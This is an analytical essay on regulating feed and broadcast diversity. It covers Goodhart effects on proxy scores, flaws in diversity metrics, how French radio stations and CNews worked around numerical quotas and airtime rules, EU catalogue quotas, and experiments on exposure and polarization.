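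They then discard every option that scores below a threshold on the measure, much as a legal minimum rules out low-scoring feeds, and examine what happens to the goal as the threshold rises. If the goal and the errors are both normally distributed, the correlation between the measure and the goal weakens very slowly among the remaining options.

The outcome is worse if the goal has a ceiling and the errors follow a power law, which makes huge errors much more common. A very high measure then mostly reflects a very large error. As the threshold rises, the goal at first improves and then falls back to about where it started. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when further optimization doesn't help the goal, and strong when it does harm. They suggest that even with a correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal, selecting fewer than the top half of the options can be counterproductive.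 Safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a user whose tastes drift towards whatever a recommender suggests, and scored the recommender with a measure that underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 versions of the recommender, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. Yet the version that scored highest on the measure achieved less than 2% of the best available result on the goal. They don't consider such a simple model compelling evidence about real platforms.

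Most of their results assume that the errors are independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop this assumption. They find a benign case, in which the measure gradually stops being informative but the goal keeps rising, when goal and error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error. In a harsher case, very large errors tend to occur where the goal is low, and raising the threshold drives the goal towards zero.

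Random labelling errors in a viewpoint score probably resemble the benign case. Using a topic score as a stand-in for viewpoints seems closer to the harsher case, because each slot given to a new topic can't go to a second opinion on a topic already covered. This is only an analogy, since the theorems describe thresholds that rise without limit, whereas most diversity scores have a maximum.

A regulator might conclude that a modest minimum diversity score is safe. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) offers some support with "Goldilocks' law", which holds that an imperfect proxy can still improve on the status quo if the optimizer is sufficiently constrained. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) object that nobody can know in advance how much optimization is too much. They are writing about general-purpose AI, where they fear the damage would be irreversible.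 The objection is weaker for feeds, because a regulator who sets the minimum too high can lower it again.

The bigger difficulty is that El-Mhamdi and Hoang's model doesn't include a platform that chooses among the options that pass the threshold. If a platform picked at random from the feeds that score at least 0.4, some users would get the other camp's videos. But the platform picks the most engaging of those feeds, so the user in the example gets none. Lowering the minimum score would only reduce the number of cooking videos in that user's feed.

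### Two camps and nothing in between

Average distance would be a flawed measure even if every item were political and every label correct. Suppose positions on the pension plan run from 0 (keep the age at 65) to 1 (raise it to 67 at once), with compromises in between. One feed has two articles at each end, and another has one article each at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

Four articles form six pairs. In the feed with two camps, four pairs have a distance of 1 and two have a distance of 0, so the mean distance is 4/6, or 0.67. In the evenly spaced feed, three pairs are 1/3 apart, two are 2/3 apart and one is 1 apart, so the mean distance is 0.56. The feed with two camps gets the higher score, even though it has two pairs of duplicates and no compromise position.

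Ohsaka and Togashi (2023), in *A Critical Reexamination of Intra-List Distance and Dispersion*, showed that this is a general problem. They scattered 1,000 random points in an ellipse and had software pick 128 of them, at each step adding the point that most increased the average distance. It picked points from the two ends and none from the middle. In a set of 3,000 films, the same method produced a list of 23 in which some films had exactly the same genres. Average distance does work well when the available items fall into two separate clusters, where it leads to a balanced selection from both.

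An alternative is the smallest distance between any two items, which researchers call dispersion. It is 0 for the feed with two camps and 0.33 for the evenly spaced one. But a single pair of duplicates reduces dispersion to 0, so a long list with one repeated item scores the same as a list of nothing but repeats.

Ohsaka and Togashi's own solution, Gaussian intra-list distance, replaces each distance d before averaging:

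adjusted distance = √(2 − 2 exp(−d² / 2σ²))

The adjusted distance levels off, so once two items are far apart, moving them further apart adds almost nothing. The setting σ determines how far that is. If σ is 0.2, the evenly spaced feed scores higher, 1.32 to 0.94. If σ is 1, the feed with two camps is ahead again, 0.59 to 0.52. A regulator would therefore have to fix σ as well as the formula. Ohsaka and Togashi set σ separately for each list, and they warn that the resulting scores are not suitable for comparing lists, which a regulator needs to do.

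In *Measuring Diversity*, Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024) set out three conditions for a reliable measure. The score must rise when items move further apart, fall when a duplicate replaces a distinct item, and not jump when distances change slightly. None of the existing measures they reviewed meets all three. Average distance fails badly on their example of sixteen points in a square, giving 0.91, the highest possible score, when four points are piled in each corner, but 0.71 when the points are spread evenly. They constructed two measures that meet all three conditions, but both take far too long to compute for practical use.

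In October 2026 a team at MIT found a partial way out. Ban, Roh and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Kernel Diversity*, place a mound of volume 1 over each item and measure the total volume that the mounds cover together. Identical items share a mound, so a duplicate adds nothing. For items on a line, the score is:

1 + Σ Δ / √(Δ² + 4σ²)

Here Δ is the gap between neighbouring items. The result is an effective number of items. With σ at 0.1, the feed with two camps counts as about two items and the evenly spaced one as about 3.6. The evenly spaced feed scores higher in this example whatever σ is.

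| Measure | Two camps | Evenly spaced |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Smallest distance | 0 | 0.33 |
| Gaussian intra-list distance, σ = 1 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Gaussian intra-list distance, σ = 0.2 | 0.94 | 1.32 |
| Geometric Kernel Diversity, σ = 0.1 | 1.98 | 3.57 |

Ban and colleagues' measure meets all three conditions for items that have positions in ordinary geometric space, and software can estimate it quickly. But someone still has to choose those positions, and a cooking video would presumably be placed far from every opinion about pensions, so the measure would give it almost full credit.

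### Slots at the bottom of the feed

Some diversity formulas, such as average distance, also ignore the order of items in a feed. Suppose three of the ten slots go to the other camp, and the platform puts them last. If attention is proportional to 1/rank, those slots get 1/8 + 1/9 + 1/10 = 0.336 out of a total of 2.929, so 30% of the slots get only 11.5% of the attention.

If the user also clicks these items a fifth as readily as the others, their share of clicks is:

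(0.115 × 0.2) / (0.885 + 0.115 × 0.2) = 2.5%

The platform can truthfully report that 30% of the feed comes from the other side, although only one click in forty goes to those items. Ranking by predicted engagement automatically puts them last. With the likes predicted earlier, 0.20 and 0.04, placing them in the last three slots reduces the platform's expected likes by 9%, while placing them in the first three would reduce expected likes by 50%. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents a standard version of diversified recommendation, which adds up the items' relevance and subtracts a penalty for similar pairs. It lists position among this version's omissions. Rank weights like RADio's would account for placement, but not for whether anyone clicks.

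Real click data can exaggerate the gap between what people see and what they choose, because many people click too rarely to have a varied record. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* found this for categories of news, but people may skip opposing opinions more often than they skip unfamiliar subjects.

Users can also avoid a varied list by going elsewhere in the app. *WatchLens* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,000 popular short videos in five categories. One group got recommendations from the same category as the video they were watching, and the other got an even mix of all five. People with the mixed list went back to the home feed more often, but they left the platform at about the same rate as the other group. If a rule covered only the list beside the video, some users would return to the home feed, which the rule wouldn't cover.

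### Averages across users

If the law applies to a platform's average score, the platform can also choose whose feeds to diversify. Suppose half of its users have broad interests and score 0.8, and the other half see one subject and score 0. The average is already 0.4, so a minimum of 0.4 requires no changes to anyone's feed. If the minimum rises to 0.42, the easiest response is to add a little more variety for the people who already like it.

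*Adaptive Quality-Diversity Trade-offs for Large-Scale Batch Recommendation* (2026) notes that users may differ in their tolerance for diversity, which affects their engagement. A platform that adjusts to each user's tolerance will keep more users happy but give the least variety to those with the narrowest feeds. Logé calls an average minimum "a rather weak notion" for this reason and prefers a minimum for each user. She also asks whether it is fair to withhold variety from someone who has never shown that they want it, since a person in a filter bubble has had little chance to.

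Average diversity scores can hide differences even when nobody is exploiting them. Ohsaka and Togashi tuned two diversification methods to nearly the same average score on films (0.870 and 0.877). The method based on the smallest distance between any two films in the list gave more uneven results, and for some users it did not diversify the list at all. Most users' lists soon included two films with identical features, which reduced the smallest distance to 0, and the software then chose the remaining films purely by predicted interest.

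Diversity scores for a whole catalogue are even easier to raise without changing what most people take in. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) measures coverage separately from concentration, because a recommender can cover many items and still give most of its exposure to a few. A news service with 1,000 articles and a million readers could show ten popular articles to everyone and each of the other 990 to only one person, then report that it had recommended its entire catalogue.

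### When variety also serves engagement

Showing more varied items doesn't always reduce engagement. Douyin's president has said that users tire of feeds with only one kind of content, and there is some evidence for this on TikTok. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) found that TikTok users rated sessions slightly higher in quality when they differed more from their viewing history, though this doesn't establish that the novelty caused the higher ratings.

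Peng, Raghavan and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations*, offer a deeper reason. Suppose a viewer wants a romance on 70% of evenings and an action film on the other 30%, and the service can recommend ten films. If it maximizes the total expected appeal of the ten, it should recommend ten romances. But the viewer will watch only one film. A tenth romance hardly improves her choice on a romantic evening, while a first action film rescues the other evenings. Under one plausible assumption about how much the films vary in appeal, the service should choose the numbers a and b that maximize:

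0.7 log a + 0.3 log b, where a + b = 10

The best mix is seven romances and three action films, but this depends on how often a film turns out to be exceptional. If exceptional films are common enough, it is better to keep searching within the favourite genre, and in one such case romances would make up about 84% of a long list.

A platform that understands its users will provide some variety without any law. If its most profitable feed already has a diversity score of 0.45, a required minimum of 0.4 changes nothing, and the regulator may credit the rule with variety that would have existed anyway. Variety provided for profit also follows the user's own tastes. If a platform allots slots in proportion to likely interest and thinks there is a 2% chance that a reader wants the other side's view of the pension plan, it would give that view one slot in fifty.

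The two aims are closer if the rule concerns viewpoints. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) compares adding random items with looking for items that bring a new viewpoint but otherwise match the user's preferences. The targeted search gives a better trade-off between engagement and polarization. The football fan, for example, might get a video in which a retired player argues against the pension plan. When the platform looks for the opposing video that reduces engagement least, it helps the regulator, because the fan is also most likely to watch that video, though it may also be the one that disagrees with her least.

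## What happened when broadcasters had to meet measurable diversity rules?

French music stations have had to meet a numerical diversity rule since 1996. Like a platform required to meet a minimum diversity score, they want the largest audience they can get, but the law limits how they can get it. The data company Yacast logs the main stations' output song by song, so researchers can check how the stations responded to the rule. A station is far simpler than a personalised feed because it plays the same songs to everyone. French television channels and European video services also have numerical rules.

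### How French songs got a quota

In June 1989 Fun Radio, a network for listeners aged 15 to 24, began regularly asking a panel of listeners what they thought of its songs. Its rivals soon did the same. *L'exposition des musiques actuelles par les radios musicales privées* (2013), a report by the Conseil supérieur de l'audiovisuel (CSA), the broadcasting regulator of the time, describes the effect on playlists. Stations had been rotating about a hundred songs, playing each one to three times a day. They cut that to between 20 and 40 songs and played some seven times a day. The panels rejected most songs in French, whose share of the music fell to about 5–10%. Playlists narrowed because stations had found a better way to predict what listeners wanted, not because anyone had set out to get rid of French songs.

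In 1992 Parliament passed a law that set no minimum share of French music and left each station's share to its agreement with the CSA. In 1994 Parliament replaced this rule with a quota. From 1 January 1996, at least 40% of the popular songs that a private station played at times of "significant" listening had to be in French or a regional language of France. Half of those had to come from new talents or new productions. In 2000 Parliament added two alternatives, a 60% quota for stations devoted to older music and a 35% quota for stations that promote young artists.

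In *Mission « flash » sur les quotas de chansons francophones*, a later review of the system, the members of parliament Provendier and Victory (2019) list its aims as defending the language, giving local work an audience, supporting French producers, promoting new talent and promoting diversity. They explain that language was the legal means of pursuing all of these in a European context. The language of the lyrics is therefore a proxy, which is why a Belgian singer counts if she sings in French but a French rock band that sings in English does not.

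Every term that the regulator had to define gave the stations some room for manoeuvre:

| What counted | How a station could use it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Any French song played for at least one minute | Play many songs briefly; some stations got through sixty French titles in one go early in the morning | Two minutes, or the whole song if it is shorter |
| Plays from 6:30 am, seven days a week | Play French songs early on Saturday and Sunday, when many people are asleep | The weekend start moved to 8:00 am |
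| Songs by a "new talent", meaning an artist or group without two gold records | Play a duet by two established stars, who count as new when they record together | Provendier and Victory suggested closing this gap in 2019 |
| Songs with more than half of their words in French | Play a song whose writer has added a few French words | None |

The CSA, the stations and the music industry agreed on the first two fixes in November 2011, almost sixteen years after the quota took full effect.

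### Ten songs for most of the quota

Repetition mattered more than any of these tricks. The quota counts plays, so the hundredth play of a hit helps a station as much as the first play of an unknown song. By 2014, according to a report for the culture ministry that Provendier and Victory cite, most commercial stations were filling the majority of their quota with about ten titles. Féron, Pouzol and colleagues (2015) told the National Assembly in *Amendement N° AC282* that ten songs made up as much as 75% of each month's French-language plays on some stations.

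*How Broadcasting Quotas Harm Program Diversity* (Perona, 2010) had already explained why this might happen. It models a station that tries to attract as many listeners as possible with a fixed number of plays. Each listener cares about one genre, and each genre has one foreign title and one French title. Listeners switch off unless they hear enough of their genre, and they tire of either title if they hear it too often. French songs are therefore only a partial substitute for foreign ones.

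Suppose the station has 100 plays, and the fans of each genre stay if they hear its foreign title four times and its French title once. That is five plays per genre, so the station can serve the 20 most popular genres. Then the government requires half of all plays to be French. Fans now need three plays of each title, six in total, to make up for the missing foreign music. The station can serve only 16 genres, so it drops the four least popular.

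| | Without a quota | Half of plays in French |
|---|---|---|
| Genres served | 20 | 16 |
| French plays | 20 | 48 |
| Different French titles | 20 | 16 |

The station plays French music more than twice as often but broadcasts fewer French titles and fewer kinds of music. Perona finds that competition strengthens this effect, because stations try to win fans of popular genres from each other.

The model overstates how inevitable repetition is because it has only one French title per genre. A station in the model can add French music to a genre only by playing that title again, whereas a real station could pick a second French song. But a second song is riskier than a hit the listener panel already likes, so the model may still describe what commercial stations would choose.

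Perona's evidence that this happened in France is suggestive. Between 1997 and 2005, the average number of times a station played a given song each week rose from 3.3 to 6.6. If that average also held for French songs, the number of French titles must have fallen, because French music's share of plays grew proportionally less. But there are no title counts from before 2003, and stations had been shortening their playlists since 1989, before any quota existed. Later counts show almost no decline. *Indicateurs de la diversité musicale dans le paysage radiophonique* (Véronique and Martiréné, 2020) gives 14,389 French-language titles on 31 stations in 2003 and 14,187 in 2008.

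In 2020 NRJ, the music station with the most audience-weighted plays in Véronique and Martiréné's data, repeated French-language songs far more than others. It played 259 French-language titles an average of 133 times each, and 6,554 other titles an average of 13 times each. French-language songs made up 28% of its plays but under 4% of its titles. Dance mixes, which can run through many tracks in an hour, may explain some of the difference in repetition.

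### French songs at quiet times

Stations can also choose when to play the required songs. Kyle and Niu (2017), in *Strategic responses to cultural quotas*, examined this with Yacast's logs of 11.5 million plays on 34 stations between January 2013 and April 2016. They combined the logs with estimates of how many people were listening in each quarter-hour.

French songs had a much smaller audience on private stations than they would have had if each station had spread its quota evenly across the day. On public stations, which depend less on advertising, their audience was larger than an even spread would have produced.

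That comparison doesn't establish why. Stations might be saving French songs for quiet periods, or people might be switching off when they hear French songs. To separate the two explanations, Kyle and Niu used only the part of the audience that the hour, the day and the month could predict. Commuters turn on the radio at eight in the morning whatever is playing, so a change in the music at that hour probably reflects the station's choice. They then estimated:

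minutes of French songs = b × ln(audience) + c × (1 if the quota applies, 0 if not) + a constant for each station

They ran the same calculation for English-language songs and for everything that isn't music. A rise of 1 in ln(audience) means an audience about 2.7 times as large.

| Per quarter of an hour | Average minutes | Change when the audience is 2.7 times as large | Change in quota hours |
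|---|---|---|---|
| French-language songs | 3.1 | −0.28 | +1.60 |
| English-language songs | 6.8 | −0.20 | −1.69 |
| Talk and advertising | 5.2 | +0.62 | +0.15 |

When more people are listening, stations air more talk and advertising and less music. French songs get about 9% less airtime than their average, and English-language songs get 3% less. Stations that gained audience between 2013 and 2016 moved French songs out of busy periods more than stations that lost audience, although this doesn't prove that the timing won them listeners.

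Kyle and Niu call the effect economically significant, but it is modest compared with the quota's effect. The larger audience reduces French music by 0.28 minutes, less than a fifth of the 1.6 minutes that quota hours add. As a share of French and English music together, French falls only from 31% to 30%. The 1.6 minutes may slightly overstate the quota's effect, since a station that has met its obligation by day has less reason to play French songs at night than it would without the rule. The method also assumes that the time of day affects music only through audience size, but a station might change its music to suit different listeners if, for example, older people listen at breakfast and teenagers in the evening.

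Later figures also point to a small effect. In 2019, on the 31 stations that Véronique and Martiréné followed, French songs had 33.7% of plays between 6 and 9 am and 37.7% between 6:30 am and 10:30 pm. Some of that gap exists because the quota doesn't apply before 6:30 on weekdays or before 8:00 at weekends. In 2024, French songs had about 38% of plays both at breakfast and across the day on a panel of 65 stations, according to the Centre national de la musique's *La diversité musicale en radio*. The two years can't be compared directly because the method changed.

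Kyle and Niu found that most stations did not fully comply with their French-language quota. The CSA recorded only seven to ten violations a year and punished them mildly. Overall, though, stations aimed close to the minimum. By 2018, Yacast's figures put French songs at 41%, one point above the legal requirement.

### The cap on the ten most-played songs

In September 2015, Féron and colleagues proposed a cap on repetition, and Parliament adopted one in a law of July 2016. If a station's ten most-played French songs make up more than half of its French-language plays in a month, the plays above that level do not count towards the quota.

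Suppose a station plays 10,000 songs in a month, 4,000 of them in French, and ten hits account for 3,000 of the French plays. The cap is half of 4,000, so 1,000 plays of the hits are still allowed but no longer count, and the station's official share drops from 40% to 30%. To get back to 40%, the station can replace 1,000 plays of the hits with other French songs. Or it can keep playing the hits and replace 667 foreign plays with lesser-known French songs, which raises both the French total and the cap. Either way, French songs outside the top ten get more airtime.

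Stations objected strongly, and the Senate wanted exemptions for those whose genre includes few French songs. Féron, Pouzol and colleagues (2016), in *Amendement N° AC188*, argued that the exemptions would let commercial stations ignore their obligations, but this second amendment lapsed. The final law included two concessions. Stations devoted to discovering music could reduce their share of French songs to 15% if all of those songs were new productions or by new talents. Others could lower their quota by five percentage points if they accepted stricter terms, which included playing each title fewer than 150 times a month in the main listening hours and playing more than a set number of titles, artists and producers.

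The CSA studied four major stations in 2019 and found that they were playing 23% to 46% more French titles. Very heavy repetition had almost disappeared. The ten leading French songs now generally made up less than half of French-language plays, as Provendier and Victory report. Judged by its own aims, this fix worked. A station can hardly reduce the share of its top ten without playing other songs more, so the measure is closely tied to what listeners hear.

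The cap covers only French songs, so stations could keep repeating foreign hits as often as they liked. Provendier and Victory found that French-language artists had three of the ten most-played songs in 2015 but two in the first half of 2019. Some independent producers complained that the cap hurt small companies most, because they had no foreign hits to make up for the lost plays. Critics also said it led stations to replace music with talk at busy times. The two MPs wanted a proper study before blaming the cap, since stations were losing listeners to streaming services anyway.

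### Was the cap behind the rise in French hits?

Larive (2021), in *Quotas Radio France*, asked the government whether it would raise the quota to 50%. The culture ministry said it had no plans to, because the cap was already having "tangible" effects. It reported that, on a panel of 42 stations, the number of French-language songs among the 100 most played had grown from 27 in 2015 to 41 in 2020.

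The ministry added that the 2020 figure was 41.4% higher than in 2019. The 2019 figure was therefore 29, so the count rose by only two in four years and then by twelve in one. A rule that took effect in 2016 could have worked slowly, but the first Covid lockdowns also came in 2020. Almost every station on the panel changed its programmes and ran special broadcasts or promotions to support French artists, whose concerts had been cancelled, according to the Centre national de la musique (2021). The public broadcaster Radio France began its own campaign in March 2020. Advertising also collapsed, which left more airtime for music of all kinds.

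Provendier and Victory give different figures. They counted 33 French songs in the top 100 in 2015 and 46 in the first half of 2019, before Covid. The two sets of figures may cover different stations. If theirs are more accurate, most of the rise came when the cap could have caused it. We would also expect a larger top-100 count and a smaller top-ten count from a rule that moves plays from the biggest French hits to the next few dozen.

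French rap had meanwhile become very popular. Véronique and Martiréné counted 124 rap titles that the 42 stations played more than 400 times in 2011, and 228 in 2019. Most new rap in France is in French, and Provendier and Victory report that Skyrock, which plays a lot of rap, easily meets its quota. Some of the extra French hits would probably have reached the top 100 without a cap.

The wider data are less flattering to the idea that French songs did better overall. These are Véronique and Martiréné's figures for the 42 stations:

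| | 2011 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| French-language titles | 18,823 | 20,594 | 22,674 |
| All titles | 101,732 | 120,425 | 135,453 |
| French share of plays | 35.0% | 33.7% | 34.9% |
| French titles played more than 400 times a year | 834 | 781 | 783 |
| Share of plays going to the ten most-played songs in any language | 3.8% | 4.6% | 5.2% |

The number of French titles grew, but more slowly than the number of titles overall, so something other than a rule about French songs was also adding variety. According to the Centre national de la musique (2020), musical diversity on the radio had risen for four years in a row by 2019. Fewer French songs reached 400 plays in 2019 than in 2011. The table has no figures for 2015, so it can't be used to isolate the cap's effect, and the 42 stations include public ones, to which the cap doesn't apply.

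Stations can widen their range while repeating their biggest hits more often, as the last row of the table shows. Someone who listens for an hour on the way to work hears mainly the hits. In 2024, the 2,000 most-played titles on the newer panel of 65 stations made up 1.4% of all titles and 66% of plays.

The Centre national de la musique has also tried a version of the Gini–Simpson index on that panel, and calculates that someone who switches station has a 72% chance of landing on a song of a different genre. This assumes equal access to all 65 stations, so the figure describes what is on offer across the country, not what someone hears if they stay on a station that plays only pop.

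### Government ministers after midnight

French television has to balance political speech as well. Under a 2017 CSA decision, a third of the airtime for political speakers goes to the president, ministers and their colleagues. Channels must divide the rest fairly among parties according to their support.

CNews, a 24-hour news channel, put much of this airtime in the middle of the night, when hardly anyone would see it. Between 1 October and 15 November 2021, it broadcast 82% of the executive's speaking time between midnight and 5:59 am, along with 53% of the time for La France Insoumise, a left-wing party. Between 6 am and midnight, the executive had 8.6% of the airtime and La France Insoumise 3.7% (Blocman, 2023, *Broadcaster must take broadcast times and conditions into account*). A recommender could do something similar by putting the other camp's videos in the last three slots of a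 feed.

The CSA ordered CNews to comply in December 2021. CNews asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to annul the order, arguing that no law or regulation said the time of day mattered. The judges accepted this point but ruled against the channel in January 2023. They reasoned that the rule exists to help viewers form their opinions, and that airtime can't do this if it falls mainly when very few people are watching. They also held that the CSA had applied the existing rule rather than created a new one after the fact.

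The case supports the view that a clear purpose makes a numerical rule harder to evade. The judges could consider what the airtime was for, so Parliament didn't have to foresee the trick and the CSA didn't have to amend its formula. Years earlier, the song quota rule had instead specified the hours when it applied. That gave stations certainty, but also an exact time after which they could stop playing French songs. Kyle and Niu found that Fun Radio played very few of them outside quota hours.

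### Counting everyone who speaks

The airtime rule had a larger gap because it covered only politicians. A channel could give each party its exact share and fill the rest of the day with presenters and commentators who all held the same opinions.

Reporters Without Borders, which campaigns for press freedom, complained about CNews in November 2021 to the CSA, then the broadcasting regulator. Arcom, which had since replaced the CSA, refused in April 2022 to act. It had checked the politicians' airtime and reasoned that one-sidedness among the other speakers could not in itself break the rules. The Conseil d'Etat held in *Association Reporters sans frontières* (2024) that Arcom had misapplied the law. Arcom had to consider the range of opinions expressed by everyone who took part in a channel's programmes, while respecting the channel's editorial freedom. The court gave Arcom six months to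 reconsider, but rejected other parts of the complaint, including the claim that CNews aired so much debate that it no longer qualified as a news channel.

In July 2024 Arcom adopted a new test that has no percentages. A channel breaks the rules if its news programmes show a "manifest and persistent imbalance" in the opinions expressed. Arcom assesses this over at least one month for a news channel and three months for a general one.

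In November 2025, Reporters Without Borders accused CNews of using the night-time trick again in March 2025. Arcom publicly disagreed, saying it had found no circumvention of the rules on politicians' airtime. In January 2026, the organisation filed a complaint about the same month under the broader test, and the complaint succeeded.

Arcom's *Plurality of thought and opinion* (2026), published on 15 June, reports that the investigation covered 168 hours of CNews's most-watched news programmes. These programmes filled 23% of the hours in a month but accounted for more than half of the channel's audience. Because Arcom selected programmes by audience size, the channel could not offset imbalance at eight in the evening with balance at four in the morning.

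The staff noted each programme's subjects, the views expressed and the room given to opposing views. Five themes dominated: security, the war in Ukraine, La France Insoumise, relations between France and Algeria, and current politics. Arcom found that speakers largely agreed with each other on all five, and that the channel presented events mostly in terms of the threat that immigration and Islam supposedly pose to French society. Presenters' views often shaped the debate. People who disagreed got less time or had their arguments dismissed without discussion. Arcom concluded that CNews had failed in its duty of pluralism and ordered it to comply.

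This test comes much closer to measuring viewpoint diversity than any count of airtime. A channel would struggle to pass by adding cooking programmes, or even by inviting one opponent a night and letting the presenter talk over them. But the test depends heavily on the regulator's judgement. Arcom's account gives no figure for how many segments were one-sided or how often its staff agreed with each other, so a channel can't easily work out how much more balance would be enough.

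Arcom's findings also list the channel's questioning of the actions of the government and the European Union as a sign of imbalance. This kind of detail worries people who don't want a state to judge opinions. Arcom is independent of ministers, and it objects to the lack of other views, not to the criticism itself. It also accepts that a channel may cover some subjects more than others and devote much of its schedule to debate.

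The order carries no fine, though a further breach could lead to sanctions. It came fifteen months after the broadcasts it concerns and more than four and a half years after the first complaint. Arcom will now monitor all four national news channels under the broader test, partly because national elections are approaching. The balance of CNews's future debates will be better evidence of whether the broader test works than the order itself.

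### European works in a video catalogue

Viewers of video services such as Netflix choose what to watch and when, so the EU regulates these services differently from television. As Perona explains, a 1989 rule reserves at least half of a television channel's transmission time, excluding news, sport, games and advertising, for European works. For video services, at least 30% of the catalogue must be European, and the services must give those works prominence. In guidelines from 2020, the European Commission recommended calculating this share by counting titles, with each season of a series as one title.

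Suppose a service offers 2,900 European titles and 7,000 others, a European share of 29.3%. It can commission an expensive new series, which adds only one title. It can also reach 30% by buying the rights to 100 unwanted old European films, or by deleting 234 of its least popular American titles. These last two methods are cheaper, but they would barely change what subscribers watch.

The quota therefore secures supply diversity. A French or Polish film has to be in the catalogue before anyone can find it, and the rule gives producers a buyer they might not otherwise have. Only the duty of prominence concerns exposure, and the EU attached no number to it. A service could place a row of European films below a dozen others on its home page, where subscribers would have to scroll to reach it. Neither duty sets a target for viewing, which is reasonable because a service can't make people watch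 Polish films. As a result, a service can meet the 30% quota while its subscribers watch mostly American series.

### Which repairs worked

The cap on the ten leading French songs is the best-documented success. It addressed one trick, used data that Yacast was already collecting, and soon affected what stations played. The Conseil d'État's ruling on night-time speech also closed a specific gap, at least in law. The 2024 ruling dealt with a much bigger problem, and its effect on what viewers see is still uncertain.

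All of these fixes were slow. The cap on repetition came twenty years after the 40% quota started. A radio station can fill its quota with the same ten songs for years without finding a better workaround, but a platform that constantly tests new versions of its recommender could find its next workaround in weeks.

Changes made to fix the quota also made it harder to administer. By 2019 about 1,000 stations had obligations under it, and Provendier and Victory admit that the regulator could hardly check them all. Larger stations used special software to meet their obligations. Latina, a Latin music station, started playing zouk, a Caribbean genre, because it needed songs that counted as French. This arguably made its output more varied, but it also moved the station away from the format it had promised the regulator.

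Different parts of the rule also began to conflict. To count as a "new production", a song needs three plays a week for two weeks in a row. The 2016 reforms encouraged some stations to play many new songs a few times each. A station that did this could play dozens of unknown French songs and get no credit for them as new productions, because it hadn't repeated them enough. Provendier and Victory proposed judging newness by release date alone.

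## Does more varied exposure change beliefs or polarization?

French regulators judged their rules by which songs stations played and who spoke on television, which doesn't show whether audiences think differently as a result. Researchers have tried to answer that question for online feeds with large experiments, nearly all in the United States, that changed the mix of sources or opinions some people saw and left other people's feeds unchanged.

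### How narrow are feeds?

A rule against narrow feeds can only help people whose feeds are narrow. The most complete measurement of how narrow feeds are comes from *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), which used company data from the summer of 2020 on Facebook's roughly 231 million American users. A Facebook model estimated each user's politics, and the researchers scored pages and groups by the politics of their audiences. The median user got 50.4% of posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups and 14.7% from sources on the other side. The rest came from sources with no clear leaning.

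About a fifth of users (20.6%) got more than three-quarters of their posts from like-minded sources, and slightly more (23.1%) got less than a quarter from them. A post counts as like-minded if its source shares the user's politics, whatever the post is about. Most of this material had nothing to do with politics. Political posts made up 6.9% of the median user's feed, and news made up 6.7%.

People tend to befriend people like themselves, so a Facebook feed would lean their way even without a recommender. According to *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), personalisation accounts for part of this lean but not most of it. Personalisation seems to matter more for news outlets. In *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, Levy (2021) randomly offered Facebook users subscriptions to liberal or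 conservative outlets. Even after people subscribed to an outlet from the other side, Facebook was less likely to show them its posts. This filtering explained more of the gap in exposure than people's reluctance to subscribe.

*From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026), a study of the 2022 French presidential campaign, found that YouTube also tended to recommend videos matching the politics of those a user had already watched. Far-left and far-right videos made up most of the political recommendations from the first step. This differs from the popular "rabbit hole" story, in which each recommendation is more extreme than the last. When Liu and colleagues collected YouTube's recommendations on two American policy issues, they found that extreme videos led to slightly more moderate ones.

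Partisan news diets may be a bigger problem on television than online. PolitiFact reports that political scientist David Broockman and David Rothschild of Microsoft Research found partisan diets to be more one-sided and more persistent on television. Most American feeds lean towards the user's side but still include the other, and a minority are close to the cocoons that regulators describe.

### Do people read what the feed adds?

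In an experiment with fairly encouraging results, Levy (2019, working version) offered 37,492 people four liberal outlets, such as MSNBC, four conservative ones, such as Fox News, or nothing. About half of those with an offer accepted at least one outlet. They visited the outlets' websites, including those of outlets they disagreed with, without being paid or reminded to read anything. The average slant of the news sites people visited differed between the group offered liberal outlets and the group offered conservative ones by about as much as it does between New York and South Carolina.

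Nyhan and colleagues instead changed the ranking. For three months around the 2020 election, they moved posts from like-minded sources down in the feeds of about half of 23,377 volunteers. Like-minded sources supplied 36.2% of what this group saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. The share from opposing sources was 27.9%, compared with 20.7%, and sources with no clear leaning gained more. The treated group reacted to more opposing posts, but to a slightly smaller proportion of those they saw. They were also more likely to engage with the like-minded posts that remained.

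Liu and colleagues built a copy of YouTube on which participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose what to watch next from four recommendations, up to four times. In the balanced version, two of the four took the same side as the last video. In the slanted version, three did. The slanted version raised the like-minded share of the videos people chose by 6 percentage points among liberals and 12 among conservatives. Random clicking would have produced a difference of about 12 points, so what people watched depended heavily on the recommendations.

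Giving people control over the feed may have less effect. In one trial, some users of a news recommender got extra controls. Overall, the political variety of the news they viewed did not differ from the control group's (*How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (2026)).

### Feelings toward opponents

"Polarization" sometimes describes the feed itself. *Democratizing News Recommenders* says one setting of its software reduced polarization because the feed contained more neutral articles and fewer strongly positive or negative ones. That is a change in exposure, and readers could still dislike their opponents as much as before.

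Levy surveyed people's attitudes about two months after the offer. Those who accepted outlets from the other side scored 0.06 standard deviations lower on an index of affective polarization than those who accepted outlets from their own side. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the first group would be less hostile than one from the second about 51.7% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

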